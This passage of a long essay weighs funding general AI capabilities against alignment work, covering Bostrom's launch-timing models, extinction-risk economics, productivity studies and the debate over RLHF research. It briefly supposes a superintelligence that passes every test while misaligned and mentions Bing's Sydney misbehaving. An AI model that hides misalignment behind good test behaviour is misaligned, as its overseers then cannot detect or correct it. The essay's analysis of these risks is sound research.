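Bostrom's argument is hard to use in support of general capabilities work, because a grant can pay for faster development but can't make anyone pause. He prefers a pause in which the leading developer gives up some of its lead to take extra precautions, but he estimates that current leads are only a few months. A government moratorium could last longer, but he worries that it might push development into the military or toward less careful countries, or become permanent. For such reasons, he says that his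 analysis doesn't by itself support any particular policy.

The advice also depends on the burst of progress, an assumption about systems nobody has built yet. If a superintelligence could behave well in every test and still be misaligned, having the finished system would help much less. Bostrom models developers who don't know the risk and learn about it from pass-or-fail tests. Their best policy is to launch early if the tests go well and wait longer if they don't. With five years of slow progress beforehand, testing lengthens the average pause from 1.3 to 3.2 years and lowers the average risk at launch from 20% to 17%, but only if developers act on the results.

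### Whose deaths count

Even on the person-affecting view, the best launch date differs from person to person. Suppose P is 20%. A patient with a 10% chance of dying this year benefits from waiting another year only if the wait cuts P by more than 8 percentage points. A healthy 20-year-old with a 0.07% chance of dying benefits if it cuts P by more than 0.06 points. Bostrom argues that old, sick and poor people should generally prefer an earlier launch, because they have less to lose or less time to wait. Giving extra weight to the worst off would therefore make the best launch date earlier.

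One view that would push it back is that a person who has lived about 70 years has already had a full life. He thinks this confuses old age with the illness and loneliness that now come with it, and that a successful superintelligence would remove much of both.

Waiting for safer AI does less harm if something else keeps people alive in the meantime. Bostrom calculates that if people became confident that medicine, without superintelligence, would cut age-related decline by 90% within five years, a 50-year wait would do less harm than a ten-year wait does now. Targeted work on aging, or medical AI well short of superintelligence, would therefore weaken the case for hurrying. Bostrom doubts that such AI would reduce deaths quickly, because clinical trials and worldwide delivery take time. A critic objects that he works out what a medical breakthrough would change but never estimates how likely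 one is, which makes superintelligence look like the only way to avoid death from aging.

The best-known argument for patience is also Bostrom's. His 2003 paper *Astronomical Waste* takes the impersonal view and shows that even a very long delay can be worthwhile if it lowers existential risk. This resembles Beckstead's first calculation, in which even a tiny cut in extinction risk outweighed decades of faster progress. As the mathematician Olle Häggström recalls in *Full speed ahead!*, Bostrom estimated in 2013 that cutting existential risk by a millionth of a percentage point is worth at least 100 million lives, which is more than the number of people who will die in the next year and a half.

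This arithmetic assumes that nothing else destroys civilization during the delay. A 2021 model by Binder, which Bostrom cites, includes that possibility. In it, the best time to launch is when the yearly percentage growth in the chance of a safe launch equals the yearly chance of extinction from other causes. This is the waiting rule again, with m now standing for that chance of extinction. The table compares the two moral views, assuming a 0.1% yearly chance of extinction from other causes and a risk from AI that falls by a tenth each year.

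| Cost of waiting a year | m | Fall in P needed when P is 20% | Launch when P reaches | Wait if P starts at 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction from other causes | 0.1% | 0.08 points | 1% | 29 years |
| Individual deaths at today's rate | 0.76% | 0.6 points | 7% | 10 years |
| Individual deaths at a constant 1 in 40 | 2.5% | 2 points | 20% | None |

(The waits are slightly shorter than those from Bostrom's formula because the simple rule ignores the value of the years people live while they wait.)

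How much risk is acceptable therefore depends heavily on whose lives count. At today's death rate, someone who counts only existing people would accept about seven times as much risk as someone who also counts everyone who might live later. Even the second person would launch eventually, because a constant yearly chance of extinction makes extinction certain in the long run.

The same rule suggests why governments may launch too soon. A government that fears destruction in a war may apply the rule to its own survival instead of humanity's. If it thinks it has a 1% chance of being destroyed each year, it will launch when P falls to about 9%.

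### Preferences and consent

Häggström accepts that someone can calculate what the person-affecting view implies, but he objects to what Bostrom chose to publish. He calls the focus on existing people "a kind of deniability clause" because readers will come away with a case for speed, while Bostrom can answer objections by saying he was only working out what one view implies. Bostrom leaves the impersonal analysis for future work, which may come too late. Häggström particularly fears that the paper will encourage policymakers and the heads of AI companies.

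Häggström also thinks the model misrepresents what people want. He expects that most ordinary people wouldn't accept even a 1% risk of an AI apocalypse for the chance to live to 1,000. He offers no survey, so this is a guess, but Bostrom doesn't show that people would accept the risks in his tables either. Häggström wants the consent of a solid majority of the world's population, but not of everyone, since requiring that would amount to a ban. He complains that the paper doesn't mention consent at all.

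A commenter on *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* similarly says of the surgery comparison that the patient's own wishes play no part in the analysis. Bostrom replies that one can study how a choice affects various interests without deciding who should make it. He adds that he wouldn't call the person-affecting view correct, or endorse it all things considered. He thinks it might be one part of a more plausible view, or one party in a "moral parliament", an imagined assembly in which different moral theories bargain.

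He also agrees that people care about others, which gives them a reason to want a later launch if they worry about their children, or an earlier one if they worry about their parents. But he concedes that the wish for the world not to end would have to be part of the analysis he set aside.

Another commenter argues that if earlier generations had reasoned this way, they would have gambled everything on very slim chances of immortality. Bostrom answers that governments do far more for their current citizens than for people who might live in future millennia, so he thinks the person-affecting view describes governments' behavior better than a view that counts all possible people equally. The commenter accepts that people care less about future generations, but says this is very different from not minding if humanity dies out.

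That distinction matters a great deal for Bostrom's results. Another commenter reran his basic model, supposing that people would give up 10% of their life expectancy for the sake of all future generations, and found the best launch date very sensitive to the change. The simple waiting rule gives a similar result. With Bostrom's death rate of 1 in 40, and a risk of 20% that falls by a tenth each year, people who care only about themselves should launch almost immediately. If they have a fairly modest concern for the future, and will accept a one-tenth lower chance of getting the long life, they can wait about ten years, which cuts the risk at launch by about two-thirds, to less than 7%.

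The objection about consent remains whether we use Bostrom's numbers or these revised ones. A launch could raise average life expectancy and still impose a risk on billions of people who would have chosen to wait.

### When faster progress is safer

Economists have studied whether faster technological progress raises or lowers the total risk of catastrophe. If it lowers the risk, even people who take the impersonal view have a reason to support general capabilities work. *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2025) begins with dangers that depend on the level of technology. Nuclear weapons, for example, threaten the world in every year that countries have them and lack a reliable way to prevent their use.

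Let A be the level of technology, δ(A) the rate of risk at that level, and Ȧ the speed at which technology advances. The world spends time dA/Ȧ on each small step dA, so cumulative risk is

X = ∫ δ(A)/Ȧ dA

The chance of surviving forever is e^(−X), where X is the annual risk added up over all future years. Suppose the world must pass through a dangerous stretch of technology, with a risk of 0.2% a year until it gets through and negligible risk afterward. If this takes 50 years, X is 0.1 and the chance of survival is about 90%. If it takes 25 years, X is 0.05 and the chance is about 95%. If the world stopped halfway, the risk would continue every year and eventually be fatal. A project that speeds up progress now and slows it later could raise or lower X.

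The result changes if safety improves with time instead of with technology. Trammell and Aschenbrenner give an example in which the yearly risk is the technology level A multiplied by a policy factor that shrinks as 1/(1 + t)². If A grows as (1 + t)^0.5, the cumulative risk X is 2 and humanity has about a 14% chance of surviving. If A grows as (1 + t)^1.5, X is infinite and catastrophe is certain. Soares's argument about serial research has the same structure, since he thinks part of alignment takes a fixed number of years however fast capabilities advance.

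Trammell and Aschenbrenner think that policy would normally respond to progress. As people become richer, extra consumption matters less to them and survival matters more, so they should be willing to give up more consumption for safety. Expecting fast growth also makes the future more valuable, and so more worth protecting. They conclude that faster progress under optimal policy probably lowers cumulative risk or leaves it unchanged. But optimal policy is a strong condition, since a company racing its rivals may spend less on safety as AI advances faster.

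Other dangers come from the act of developing a technology, such as an experiment in a virus laboratory or the launch of a misaligned superintelligence. For these, Trammell and Aschenbrenner multiply the rate of risk by Ȧ^ζ, so cumulative risk becomes

X = ∫ Ȧ^(ζ−1) f dA

where f measures how dangerous each step is. If ζ is 1, the speed cancels out. Every step has to happen once, and taking the steps faster packs the same total risk into less time. If ζ is 2, because simultaneous experiments are more dangerous than experiments done in sequence, doubling the speed doubles X. A better policy response could still offset some of this.

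The launch of a superintelligence is mainly a danger of this second kind. General capabilities work could therefore shorten the world's exposure to nuclear war or engineered pandemics while leaving the risk from AI unchanged or making it larger. For someone who thinks AI is the greatest danger, that shorter exposure is a weak reason to do the work. Capabilities work helps more against the misuse of existing AI systems, if better AI would provide a defense.

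In a 2024 model that Bostrom summarizes, the economist Charles Jones asks how long a planner should run an AI that speeds up growth but carries a constant yearly risk of extinction. The answer depends heavily on how quickly extra consumption loses its value. To see why, consider a simplified calculation in which the AI makes consumption grow by 10% a year and has a 1% chance each year of killing everyone. Running it for longer is worthwhile as long as a year of life is worth less than ten times a year's consumption. Suppose a year of life is worth six times a year's consumption at the start, when consumption c is 1.

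If utility is logarithmic, so that each doubling of consumption (c) adds the same amount of well-being, the value of a year of life rises slowly, as 6 + ln c. It reaches ten after 40 years, when the total chance of extinction is 33%. If extra consumption loses value faster, with a risk aversion of two, the value of a year of life is 7c − 1 and reaches ten after four and a half years, when the total chance of extinction is about 4%.

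Jones finds that the planner should accept a much higher total risk if the AI also makes people live longer. Extra income adds less and less to a life that is already comfortable, but extra years of good life don't lose their value in the same way. A funder who wants benefits outside alignment to decide the matter therefore needs evidence that more capable AI will keep people alive, which counts for much more than evidence that it will make them richer.

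## What capability gains have done for other problems

AI speeds up only some of the steps between a better model and a cured patient. Suppose it makes a share s of the work k times as fast and leaves the rest alone. The faster part then takes s/k of the original time and the rest still takes 1 − s, so the whole process runs

1/((1 − s) + s/k)

times as fast. If AI does half the work ten times as fast, the whole runs about 1.8 times as fast. An AI that did its half a hundred times as fast would raise this only to 1.98, and no AI could raise it above 2. But halving the time that the other half takes would raise it from 1.8 to 3.3. Once AI does its part quickly, a funder can gain much more by working on whatever is still slow.

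### Which fields should gain most

Amodei, who runs Anthropic, discusses these limits in his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. He asks how much extra intelligence adds when something else is the limit, as economists ask how much an extra worker adds when machines are scarce. Extra intelligence helps less when experiments take a fixed time, data are missing, a system is inherently unpredictable, or laws and habits stand in the way. Particle physicists, for instance, have plenty of theories but too little accelerator data to choose between them, so smarter physicists might not do much better.

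Amodei is far more hopeful about biology. He guesses that millions of copies of an AI smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields could bring 50 to 100 years of biological progress in five to ten years. By the formula, a tenfold speedup requires AI to accelerate more than 90% of the work, however fast the AI is. Amodei thinks the share could be that high because he imagines AI doing nearly everything a biologist does, including choosing experiments and directing the people or robots who carry them out.

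He also thinks that a few discoveries drive most progress in biology, and that researchers could often have made them sooner. Biologists had known about CRISPR, part of a bacterial immune system, since the 1980s, but took another 25 years to realize they could use it to edit genes. The missing idea seems to have caused more of that delay than slow experiments did. Many such discoveries don't depend on one another, so researchers could pursue them at the same time. The formula limits how fast one project can go, but a field with enough laboratories can still make ten times as many discoveries by running ten times as many projects.

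Clinical trials are harder to speed up. Amodei attributes much of their slowness to drugs that barely work, because detecting a small effect takes a large study. COVID vaccines worked well and won approval in nine months. He thinks very effective drugs could get through trials in about a year, but this depends on AI finding such drugs. He also acknowledges that his essay is a set of guesses, and his company sells AI.

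### More code than products

Software should be an easy case, since programmers don't have to wait for cells to grow. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, where programmers store and share code. It matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active developer from the same week one year earlier, and compared what the two produced afterward. The table shows the combined effect of autocomplete, agents that work alongside the developer and agents that work alone.

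| Measure | Output compared with no AI tools |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests (changes submitted for review) | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases | 1.3 times |

If commits measure how much faster the coding went, the formula implies that coding makes up about 36% of the work behind a release. Using lines of code instead gives 24%, though AI may write longer code for the same job.

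Demirer and colleagues also estimate the elasticity of substitution between AI output and human effort, which measures how easily one can replace the other. Their figure is 0.25, so extra code is of little use unless people also do more reviewing. The bottleneck formula turns out to be a special case with an elasticity of 0.5. If human effort stays constant, the version for any elasticity σ is

((1 − s) + s × k^((σ − 1)/σ))^(σ/(σ − 1))

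At an elasticity of 0.25, a tenfold gain on half of a step multiplies its output by only 1.26, compared with 1.8 in the simple formula. The simple formula assumes that a programmer who saves an hour of coding can spend it on the remaining work. The lower estimate suggests that only part of the saved time can be used this way, perhaps because different people write the code and approve it.

The gains shrink again when the software reaches its users. On four large app marketplaces, the number of new apps has grown since mid-2025, but people's total use of new apps in the three months after release hasn't. Either the additional apps are poor or people need longer to find them, and the data don't show which. They also exclude software that companies write for their own use, where the benefits could be larger.

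Autocomplete alone raised releases by 10%, and all three kinds of tool together raised them by 30%. The newer tools combined better models with a different way of working, so it is hard to tell how much of the gain came from the models. The effects did follow the dates of major model launches, which suggests that the models mattered.

The study isn't a randomized trial, but its results broadly agree with those of some randomized trials. *The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work* (Cui, Demirer and colleagues, 2025) pooled three trials of autocomplete with 4,867 developers and found a 26% increase in completed tasks, with a standard error of 10 percentage points. Trials of agents have had less consistent results. In one that Demirer and colleagues cite, AI tools made experienced developers 19% slower.

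### Proofs that people still have to check

Recent gains in mathematics are easier to credit to better models, because a proof needs no laboratory. In *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* (August 2026), OpenAI claimed to have solved or made substantial progress on ten long-standing problems. Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about AI, notes that OpenAI put the cost at under $2,000 per problem but didn't report how many other problems it had spent that much on without success. Without that number, nobody can calculate the average cost of a solved problem with failures included. Experts told Scientific American that two of the most exciting results used ideas from recent papers without citing them properly.

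A much larger claim followed on September 8. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) presents a proof about the equations that describe how fluids move. For about 90 years, mathematicians had wanted to know whether a smooth three-dimensional flow can develop a singularity, a point where the speed grows without limit in a finite time. The proof describes a vortex that shrinks and spins ever faster while its total energy stays finite.

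According to International Business Times' *OpenAI Says AI Agents Solved $1M Navier-Stokes Math Problem In 88 Hours*, about 10,000 AI agents found the proof in 88 hours. Another model then took 17 hours to translate it into Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of a proof. The agents produced roughly 130 billion tokens (pieces of text), so the result also depended on more computing power than an ordinary mathematics department could afford.

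When OpenAI announced the proof, no independent mathematician had verified it, and the Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers a $1 million prize for a solution, hadn't accepted it. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) treated the problem as solved but noted the controversy. The Lean check is strong evidence that the steps follow from one another, but people still have to confirm that the formal statement matches the original problem. Howlett's *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy* also describes a dispute about the proof's origins, in which OpenAI denied all the allegations.

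Checking proofs can take longer than producing them. In February, OpenAI published attempts at all ten problems in First Proof, a test that experts wrote to see whether AI could do research-level mathematics. Digital Watch's *OpenAI model revises proof claim* reports that, after hearing from specialists, the company thought at least five were likely correct. It no longer believed one that it had earlier thought was correct, and specialists were still reviewing several others. Formal checking in Lean should reduce this bottleneck.

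Axios' *AI is changing math* (2026) suggests that better mathematical AI could speed up medicine and engineering. Engineers already use the Navier–Stokes equations to design aircraft, and forecasters use them to predict the weather, but a proof that the equations can break down in a special case doesn't directly improve either. Engineers and forecasters may benefit more from applying AI's mathematical skill to their own problems.

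### A trial in Kenyan clinics

Penda Health, which runs clinics in and around Nairobi, gave some of its clinical officers a tool called AI Consult. Clinical officers have a three-year diploma and treat patients without a doctor present. The tool reads their notes during a visit and warns them about possible mistakes.

An earlier study of 39,849 visits, *AI-based Clinical Decision Support* (2025), found that clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors. This is encouraging, but fewer errors don't necessarily mean healthier patients.

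In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues tested whether patients did better when clinicians had the tool. In 2025 they randomly assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without it and enrolled 9,691 patients. Experts judged that treatment had failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients in the group with AI and 2.0% in the group without. After adjustment for differences between clinics and between clinicians, the odds of failure were 23% lower with AI, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher. Agweyu and colleagues conclude that the tool was safe and that any benefit is probably modest.

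In a review of 2,000 visits, clinicians with AI had 71% higher odds of recording an appropriate treatment plan. Experts examined 1,000 of the AI tool's most serious alerts and rated about 92% of the advice mostly or definitely safe and appropriate, but clinicians followed the tool's advice fully in only 19.5% of cases and partly in another 57%.

Assuming clinicians were equally likely to follow good and bad advice, they fully followed good advice in about 18% of these cases. A model that always gave good advice would raise that to 19.5%, while doubling the rate at which clinicians followed the advice would raise it to 36%. The 19.5% figure understates what a better model could do, since it might also catch mistakes the old one missed or earn more trust. The trial used GPT-4o (Michigan Public, 2026), and models have improved a lot since. Still, the figures suggest that bad advice was a smaller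 problem in the trial than clinicians not following good advice.

The two Kenyan studies can't show how much of the benefit came from the model itself. OpenAI, which worked with Penda on the earlier study, credits a capable model as one of three factors. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support* adds that the results required a tool that fitted the clinicians' routine and an active effort to get them to use it. The comparison group had no AI, so the studies measure the combined effect of the model and all this support. To isolate the model's effect, researchers would have to give two groups the same tool and training but connect the tool to different models.

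Cheap access to existing models can produce gains without any new capability. In the trial, the model cost about four cents per patient. The central estimate was five fewer treatment failures per 1,000 patients, or $8 in model fees for each failure avoided. Building and supporting the tool would cost extra, and the plausible range for the effect includes no benefit. Still, at these prices, a funder who wants to help patients in Nairobi could do a lot with existing models, and would probably get more from improving the tool and the training than from paying for a smarter model.

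### What research returns in general

Someone who thinks these studies are too narrow could start instead from the return to research as a whole. Jones and Summers (2022), in *A Calculation of the Social Returns to Innovation*, estimate it from the growth of the American economy. (This is Benjamin Jones, not the Charles Jones who modeled extinction risk.) Let g be the yearly growth in income per person, r the discount rate, and x/y the share of income that the country spends on research and development (R&D). If a year's research makes the country richer by g forever, the benefit per dollar is

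(g/r)/(x/y)

With growth of 1.8%, a discount rate of 5% and research spending of 2.7% of income, each dollar spent on research yields $13.30. Because the calculation uses total spending and total growth, it includes the cost of failed projects and the benefits that inventors don't collect.

Jones and Summers then test how far other assumptions change the figure. If research takes 20 years to pay off, the return falls to $4.90. If new ideas are useful only once companies build them into new equipment, the cost of the equipment counts too, and the return falls to between $4 and $5.30. Adding health gains and correcting for overstated inflation can raise the return above $10. They consider $5 a conservative estimate.

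*The Social Returns to Public R&D* (Fieldhouse and Mertens, 2025) also finds large returns to American government research outside defense. As Clancy explains in *Government Funding for R&D and Productivity Growth*, the paper looks for funding changes caused by something other than the state of the economy, such as the space race. The British science department, DSIT, puts the return on its civil research portfolio at £8 for every £1 invested.

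There are several reasons not to apply these figures to general AI capabilities:

- They describe research of every kind, and much of it deals with the later steps that slow AI's benefits down. About 63% of American R&D spending goes on developing particular products or processes. A dollar spent on a better general model pays for none of that.
- The $13.30 is an average, whereas a funder needs the return on the next dollar. Jones and Summers put that at anywhere from $3.70 to $11.40. In the least favorable of these cases, doubling research effort produces only 17% more innovation. AI already attracts so much private money that the next dollar could do less still.
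- The calculation relies on past growth, which didn't include a catastrophe that ended it. It therefore gives no estimate of h, the harm from acceleration.

The benefits in the main calculation also go to Americans, who are rich by world standards. If utility is logarithmic, as in one version of the extinction model above, a dollar is worth a hundred times as much to someone with a hundredth of the income. A $13 gain to the average American would then do less good than $1 given to such a person. This comparison somewhat understates the value of research, because vaccines and other inventions spread to poor countries too. Jones and Summers mention those benefits but don't estimate them beyond the advanced economies.

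### Harm from the same gains

An AI model that is better at mathematics can also be better at breaking codes. Willison notes that a few days before OpenAI announced its ten results, Anthropic reported that Claude had found weaknesses in cryptography, after the company spent $100,000 on model use. According to Axios, OpenAI's results with GPT-6 Astra included some in lattice cryptography, a family of codes meant to resist quantum computers. A careful company that finds a weakness first can warn people before criminals exploit it, but anyone with a similar model can also look for weaknesses.

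Bottlenecks can favor the attacker. Someone who discovers a flaw in widely used software can exploit it immediately, while the defenders have to write a fix and persuade thousands of organizations to install it. If AI makes 90% of an attacker's work and half of a defender's work ten times as fast, the attacker works 5.3 times as fast overall and the defender only 1.8 times as fast. These shares are hypothetical, and they would differ for a company that can update all its customers' software automatically.

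Making a biological weapon still takes laboratory work, so some of the delays that slow cures also slow weapons, but a weapon doesn't need clinical trials or a regulator's approval. Knowledge useful for cures and for weapons also overlaps. In Ren and colleagues' study of safety benchmarks, more capable models nearly always knew more that would be useful for biological weapons. A funder also can't count on the benefits arriving first. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei writes that the level of AI that raises civilizational concerns for him is the one he described in his essay on the benefits.

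In the original inequality, this means that gᵢ, the progress general work brings on problem i, can be negative. In the earlier example, general work produced 2 units through alignment and 1 through each of twelve other problems, for a total of 14. Suppose two of those problems are cybersecurity and preventing engineered pandemics, and general work does 2 units of harm on each instead of 1 unit of good. The total falls to 8, which is less than the 10 units from the alignment grant, even before the funder subtracts anything for acceleration.

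### The best alternative for each problem

Under the original inequality, general capabilities work has to beat the best targeted grant for any problem. People who defend it by its broad benefits often compare it only with alignment research. If general work yields a total of 14 units, it may beat the alignment grant but still fall short of a health grant that yields 20.

The software study suggests that this comparison can easily go wrong if benefits are estimated from how much faster people do individual tasks. In that study, a 180% increase in commits became a 30% increase in releases, so about a sixth of the gain got through. If the 12 units of benefit outside alignment had been estimated from task speed, and only a sixth reached anyone, general work would yield 2 units for alignment and 2 for other problems, or 4 in total. Targeted work on each of the other problems yielded 5 in the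 earlier example, so every targeted grant would yield more than general work. Other fields could pass on more or less than a sixth, and Demirer and colleagues warn that their estimates may not apply outside software.

Clinics, like safety researchers, can use models that companies have already paid for. Amodei expects "powerful market forces" to deliver much of AI's benefit anyway, which is one reason he usually talks about the risks.

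General work is more likely to help when a problem needs an idea that nobody has yet, as with CRISPR, and that no targeted grant is likely to find. Nobody knows how common such cases are. Even for ordinary research, the Federation of American Scientists' *Research Agenda* says that researchers in the field still can't tell what an investment produces "compared to what alternative". For AI, the comparison also depends on what companies would have built without the grant, and therefore on how much a single project can change the pace of AI at all.

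## How much one project changes the pace of AI

*Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) puts the planned 2026 capital spending of Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft at $720–740 billion, up from about $640 billion in January. The four companies spent more than $210 billion in the third quarter, 84% more than a year earlier. A $10 million grant for general capabilities work is small compared with this spending, so it may hardly change the pace of AI.

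### Spending on capabilities and on safety

Capital spending differs from research spending because it pays for things that last for years, mainly chips and buildings. Google spent about 65% of its third-quarter technical investment on servers and networking equipment and the rest on data centers. The same servers can train a new model or answer customers' questions, and researchers' salaries mostly appear elsewhere in the accounts. Goldman Sachs points out that the usual totals include some spending unrelated to AI and leave out private companies and companies outside the US. After adjusting for this, the bank estimates that AI-related investment will reach $1 trillion worldwide in 2026.

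Estimates for safety are much rougher. Longterm Wiki's *Safety Research & Resources*, last updated in January 2026, gives $150–400 million a year and about 1,100 full-time researchers, about 500 of whom work on governance. Alignment work accounts for only part of these totals. A definition that counted everything companies do to stop their products from misbehaving would give a larger figure.

Dividing $1 trillion by these amounts gives ratios from 2,500 to one to 6,700 to one. The wiki's ratio is 10,000 to one, but that would require at least $1.5 trillion of capabilities spending. Even the lower ratios exaggerate the gap, because they compare research budgets with a total that is mostly hardware, much of it for customers.

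The gap could also narrow soon. *AI safety philanthropic capital*, a 2026 model of future donations, counts about $311 billion of wealth, some of which might go to AI safety. Nearly all of it belongs to the OpenAI Foundation and Anthropic's founders, and in the base case much more of it becomes available to spend in 2028. According to the paper, this total is a poor guide to how much safety research will receive, since the owners may keep the money or give it to other causes. But if safety funding did grow tenfold, an additional alignment grant would probably achieve less than one does now.

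### What a small share of the effort does

Suppose a year's progress in AI is proportional to S^λ, where S is total spending and λ measures how well extra money turns into extra progress. If λ is 1, doubling the spending doubles the progress. If λ is below 1, returns diminish. A project that adds a small amount x to one year's spending then brings every later milestone forward by about

λx/S years

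If S is $1 trillion and λ is 1, a $10 million grant brings later milestones forward by about five minutes. In the least favorable case that Jones and Summers consider for ordinary research, doubling the effort produces only 17% more innovation. That corresponds to a λ of 0.23, which reduces the five minutes to just over one. If only a tenth of the trillion goes toward better models, the grant is ten times as large a share of the relevant effort, and the range becomes 12 to 53 minutes.

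As the reply to Conjecture pointed out, an advance by one project brings later milestones forward by only as much time as the rest of the field would have needed to make the same advance. This applies even though AI systems now do a growing part of AI research and each advance can speed up the next. If later milestones also have to wait for new chips and data centers, they come forward by less.

The effect is smaller still if another team would have found the same method anyway. If they would have found it six months later, the project gives the world only six extra months of use. The other team can then work on something else, which may also be useful, but they would probably have done that work eventually too.

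In *The case for aligning narrowly superhuman models* (2021), Ajeya Cotra, then at the funder Open Philanthropy, proposed that alignment researchers take models that seemed to know more than some people about a subject, such as health, and work out how to get the best advice out of them. One objection was that impressive results would attract money to AI. Cotra replied that the world already spent about a hundred times as much on AI as on this kind of alignment work, so an extra dollar of it would have to draw in about $100 of AI investment to speed up both by the same proportion. She thought this unlikely because it is hard to attract that much investment per dollar even on purpose, although she accepted that exciting demonstrations attract more investment than written arguments do.

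Cotra's $100 limit is the ratio test from earlier, with effort measured in dollars. Everyone else produces one unit of alignment for every hundred of capability, so R is 0.01, and a project passes if it causes less than $100 of AI investment per dollar of alignment. With the 2026 figures, the limit would be between $2,500 and $6,700. A project that causes $1,000 of investment per dollar would pass under that limit and fail under Cotra's, without being any better for alignment, which is the weakness of the ratio test noted earlier.

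### The dispute over human feedback

Training on human feedback is the best-documented case of safety researchers possibly speeding up AI. Paul Christiano led early work on it at OpenAI, including a 2020 paper on training a model to summarize Reddit posts. Ajeya Cotra guessed that without him, nobody would have produced a comparable paper for another year or so.

In *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (2023), Christiano assessed the effects of research on reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). He argued that researchers needed to implement the basic method before they could study its failures or build anything better. He also expected safety researchers to cause only a small part of capabilities progress, because they are few and aren't trying to accelerate it. As human feedback became more commercially valuable, it became more certain that others would have developed it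 anyway. Long afterward, he added a "wild" guess that his work from 2017 to 2020, including early language model training, had sped up progress by a few tenths of a percent and brought powerful AI forward by perhaps a few days. The two figures are consistent, since 0.3% of three years is about three days.

One commenter objected to Christiano's claim that human feedback did little for companies' profits at the time. ChatGPT had just become a huge success, and the commenter credited human feedback with most of its advantage over GPT-3. The commenter also argued that ChatGPT had set off a race between Google and Microsoft and led to about $10 billion of extra investment in AI. Christiano answered that ChatGPT succeeded mainly because OpenAI had trained it to converse with users and let many more people try it, and because the public hadn't noticed how good language models had become. He thought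 that training on well-written example conversations would have worked about as well, and that people would have noticed the progress by the release of GPT-4 anyway.

The commenter turned out to be using a very broad measure of AI investment, $200–500 billion a year. Christiano accepted $10 billion as 2–5% of that. He estimated that the release of ChatGPT had brought advanced AI forward by one to four weeks. The commenter thought that the extra money was more likely than most to go toward very advanced AI, and put the effect at eight to sixteen weeks.

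The rest of the disagreement was mostly about what would have replaced human feedback as a training method. The commenter pointed to Sydney, the chatbot that Microsoft released in its Bing search engine in early 2023, which behaved so badly that the commenter considered it commercially useless. If Microsoft had trained Sydney with the next best method after human feedback, its behavior suggested that human feedback had made a large difference. But the claim about Microsoft's method was a guess, and others thought Microsoft had simply trained it poorly.

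Christiano also complained that if every event got this much credit, the effects would add up to far more investment than there was. He later conceded that the effects of independent events don't have to add up this way, although their variances do. If yearly investment has a standard deviation of $100 billion, a hundred independent events could each have moved it up or down by $10 billion. Many people in the field can therefore each have had a noticeable effect on its pace.

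Another objection to Christiano was that if other people would have developed human feedback anyway, his work did no good either. He replied that "doing things sooner and in a different way matters", and that this is the main effect of most work in science and engineering. This reply is right, but it applies to harms too. If Christiano's work gave alignment researchers human feedback a year earlier, companies also got the method a year earlier.

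### Projects that matter more than their budgets

The five-minute estimate assumes that the grant advances AI as much as the same amount of average AI spending, but a good project may have a very different effect. Someone replying to Cotra's post argued that alignment researchers often work close to the frontier, while most AI money goes to things with little connection to very advanced AI. Someone else answered that people trying to help alignment should usually be worse at advancing capabilities than people who are trying to do so. Both can be true, since a safety researcher at an AI company may contribute less to capabilities than a colleague who works on them directly, but still far more per dollar than average spending on data centers.

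Ideas can also spread, because every developer can use a published training method at once, while a chip can run only one company's work at a time. Suppose a $10 million project finds a method that lets the whole field progress 1% faster, six months before anyone else would have found it. Later milestones would then arrive nearly two days earlier (1% of six months), which is about 500 times the effect of the same money spent on average AI investment. Most projects find no such method, so the expected effect is smaller, but a project with a one-in-fifty chance of finding one would still have about ten times the expected effect of the same amount of average investment.

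A critic of advancing selected AI skills, such as conceptual reasoning, noted the tension between calling such a skill easy to improve and denying that a small group can speed up general AI. Suppose a project brings conceptual reasoning forward by six months, and a quarter of that gain carries over to AI research. The project then brings AI research ability forward by a month and a half, whatever its share of the world's AI budget. A supporter who calculates the project's benefit from the six months can't calculate its harm from its budget share.

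The supporter has to show that very little of the gain carries over, which the experiment described earlier would test. The skill may also turn out to be hard to improve, in which case the project does little harm or good.

The commenter, who admitted that their memory might be wrong, recalled that before ChatGPT people had dismissed the danger that work on human feedback would accelerate AI. They did so partly by reasoning that if a lack of human feedback were holding back commercial products, companies would already be working on it. Some of the same people defended their work by saying that nobody else would have done it soon. Christiano said that he had always expected others to develop the method eventually, and saw the value in getting it earlier. Companies can overlook a profitable method for a while, so their lack of interest in a skill is only weak evidence that improving it won't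 accelerate AI.

### Small effects on both sides

Let d be the number of years by which a project brings general AI progress forward. Let B be the good done by a year's acceleration, through earlier cures and other inventions, and H the harm, through less time for alignment. For small d, the net effect is about

(B − H)d

Replacement and diminishing returns make d smaller, but they don't change whether B is larger than H. If companies would soon have made the same advance without a capabilities grant, the grant does little to accelerate AI, but it also does little to get new drugs to patients sooner. In the original inequality, the benefits of general work and the harm h shrink together, while the value of the targeted grant stays the same. A small effect on pace can therefore never make general capabilities work the better grant, and if B is larger than H, it makes general work less attractive.

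This is true even if alignment needs a long stretch of serial research, as Soares thinks. Losing five minutes could then be fatal, but the chance that the deadline falls within those five minutes is tiny.

Cotra and Christiano used the argument differently, to defend alignment research with capability side effects. Most of the benefit they claimed didn't come from reaching powerful AI sooner. If such a project does an amount of good a through alignment, its total effect is a + (B − H)d. If d is small enough, a is the main term, so the argument works. General capabilities work gets most of its value from making capable AI available sooner, so it has no comparable term. A capabilities grant might have such a term if it gave a more careful company the lead, or produced a useful tool that companies would otherwise have ignored. The case for the grant would then rest on that effect, and most of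 the work it funded would be targeted.

Even a small d can matter. About 170,000 people die each day, or about 600 every five minutes. A funder who thinks that earlier AI would save most of them without adding risk could consider this a good return on $10 million. But if each year of acceleration adds even one percentage point to the risk of extinction, five minutes of acceleration would cause about 800 deaths in expectation, counting only people alive today.

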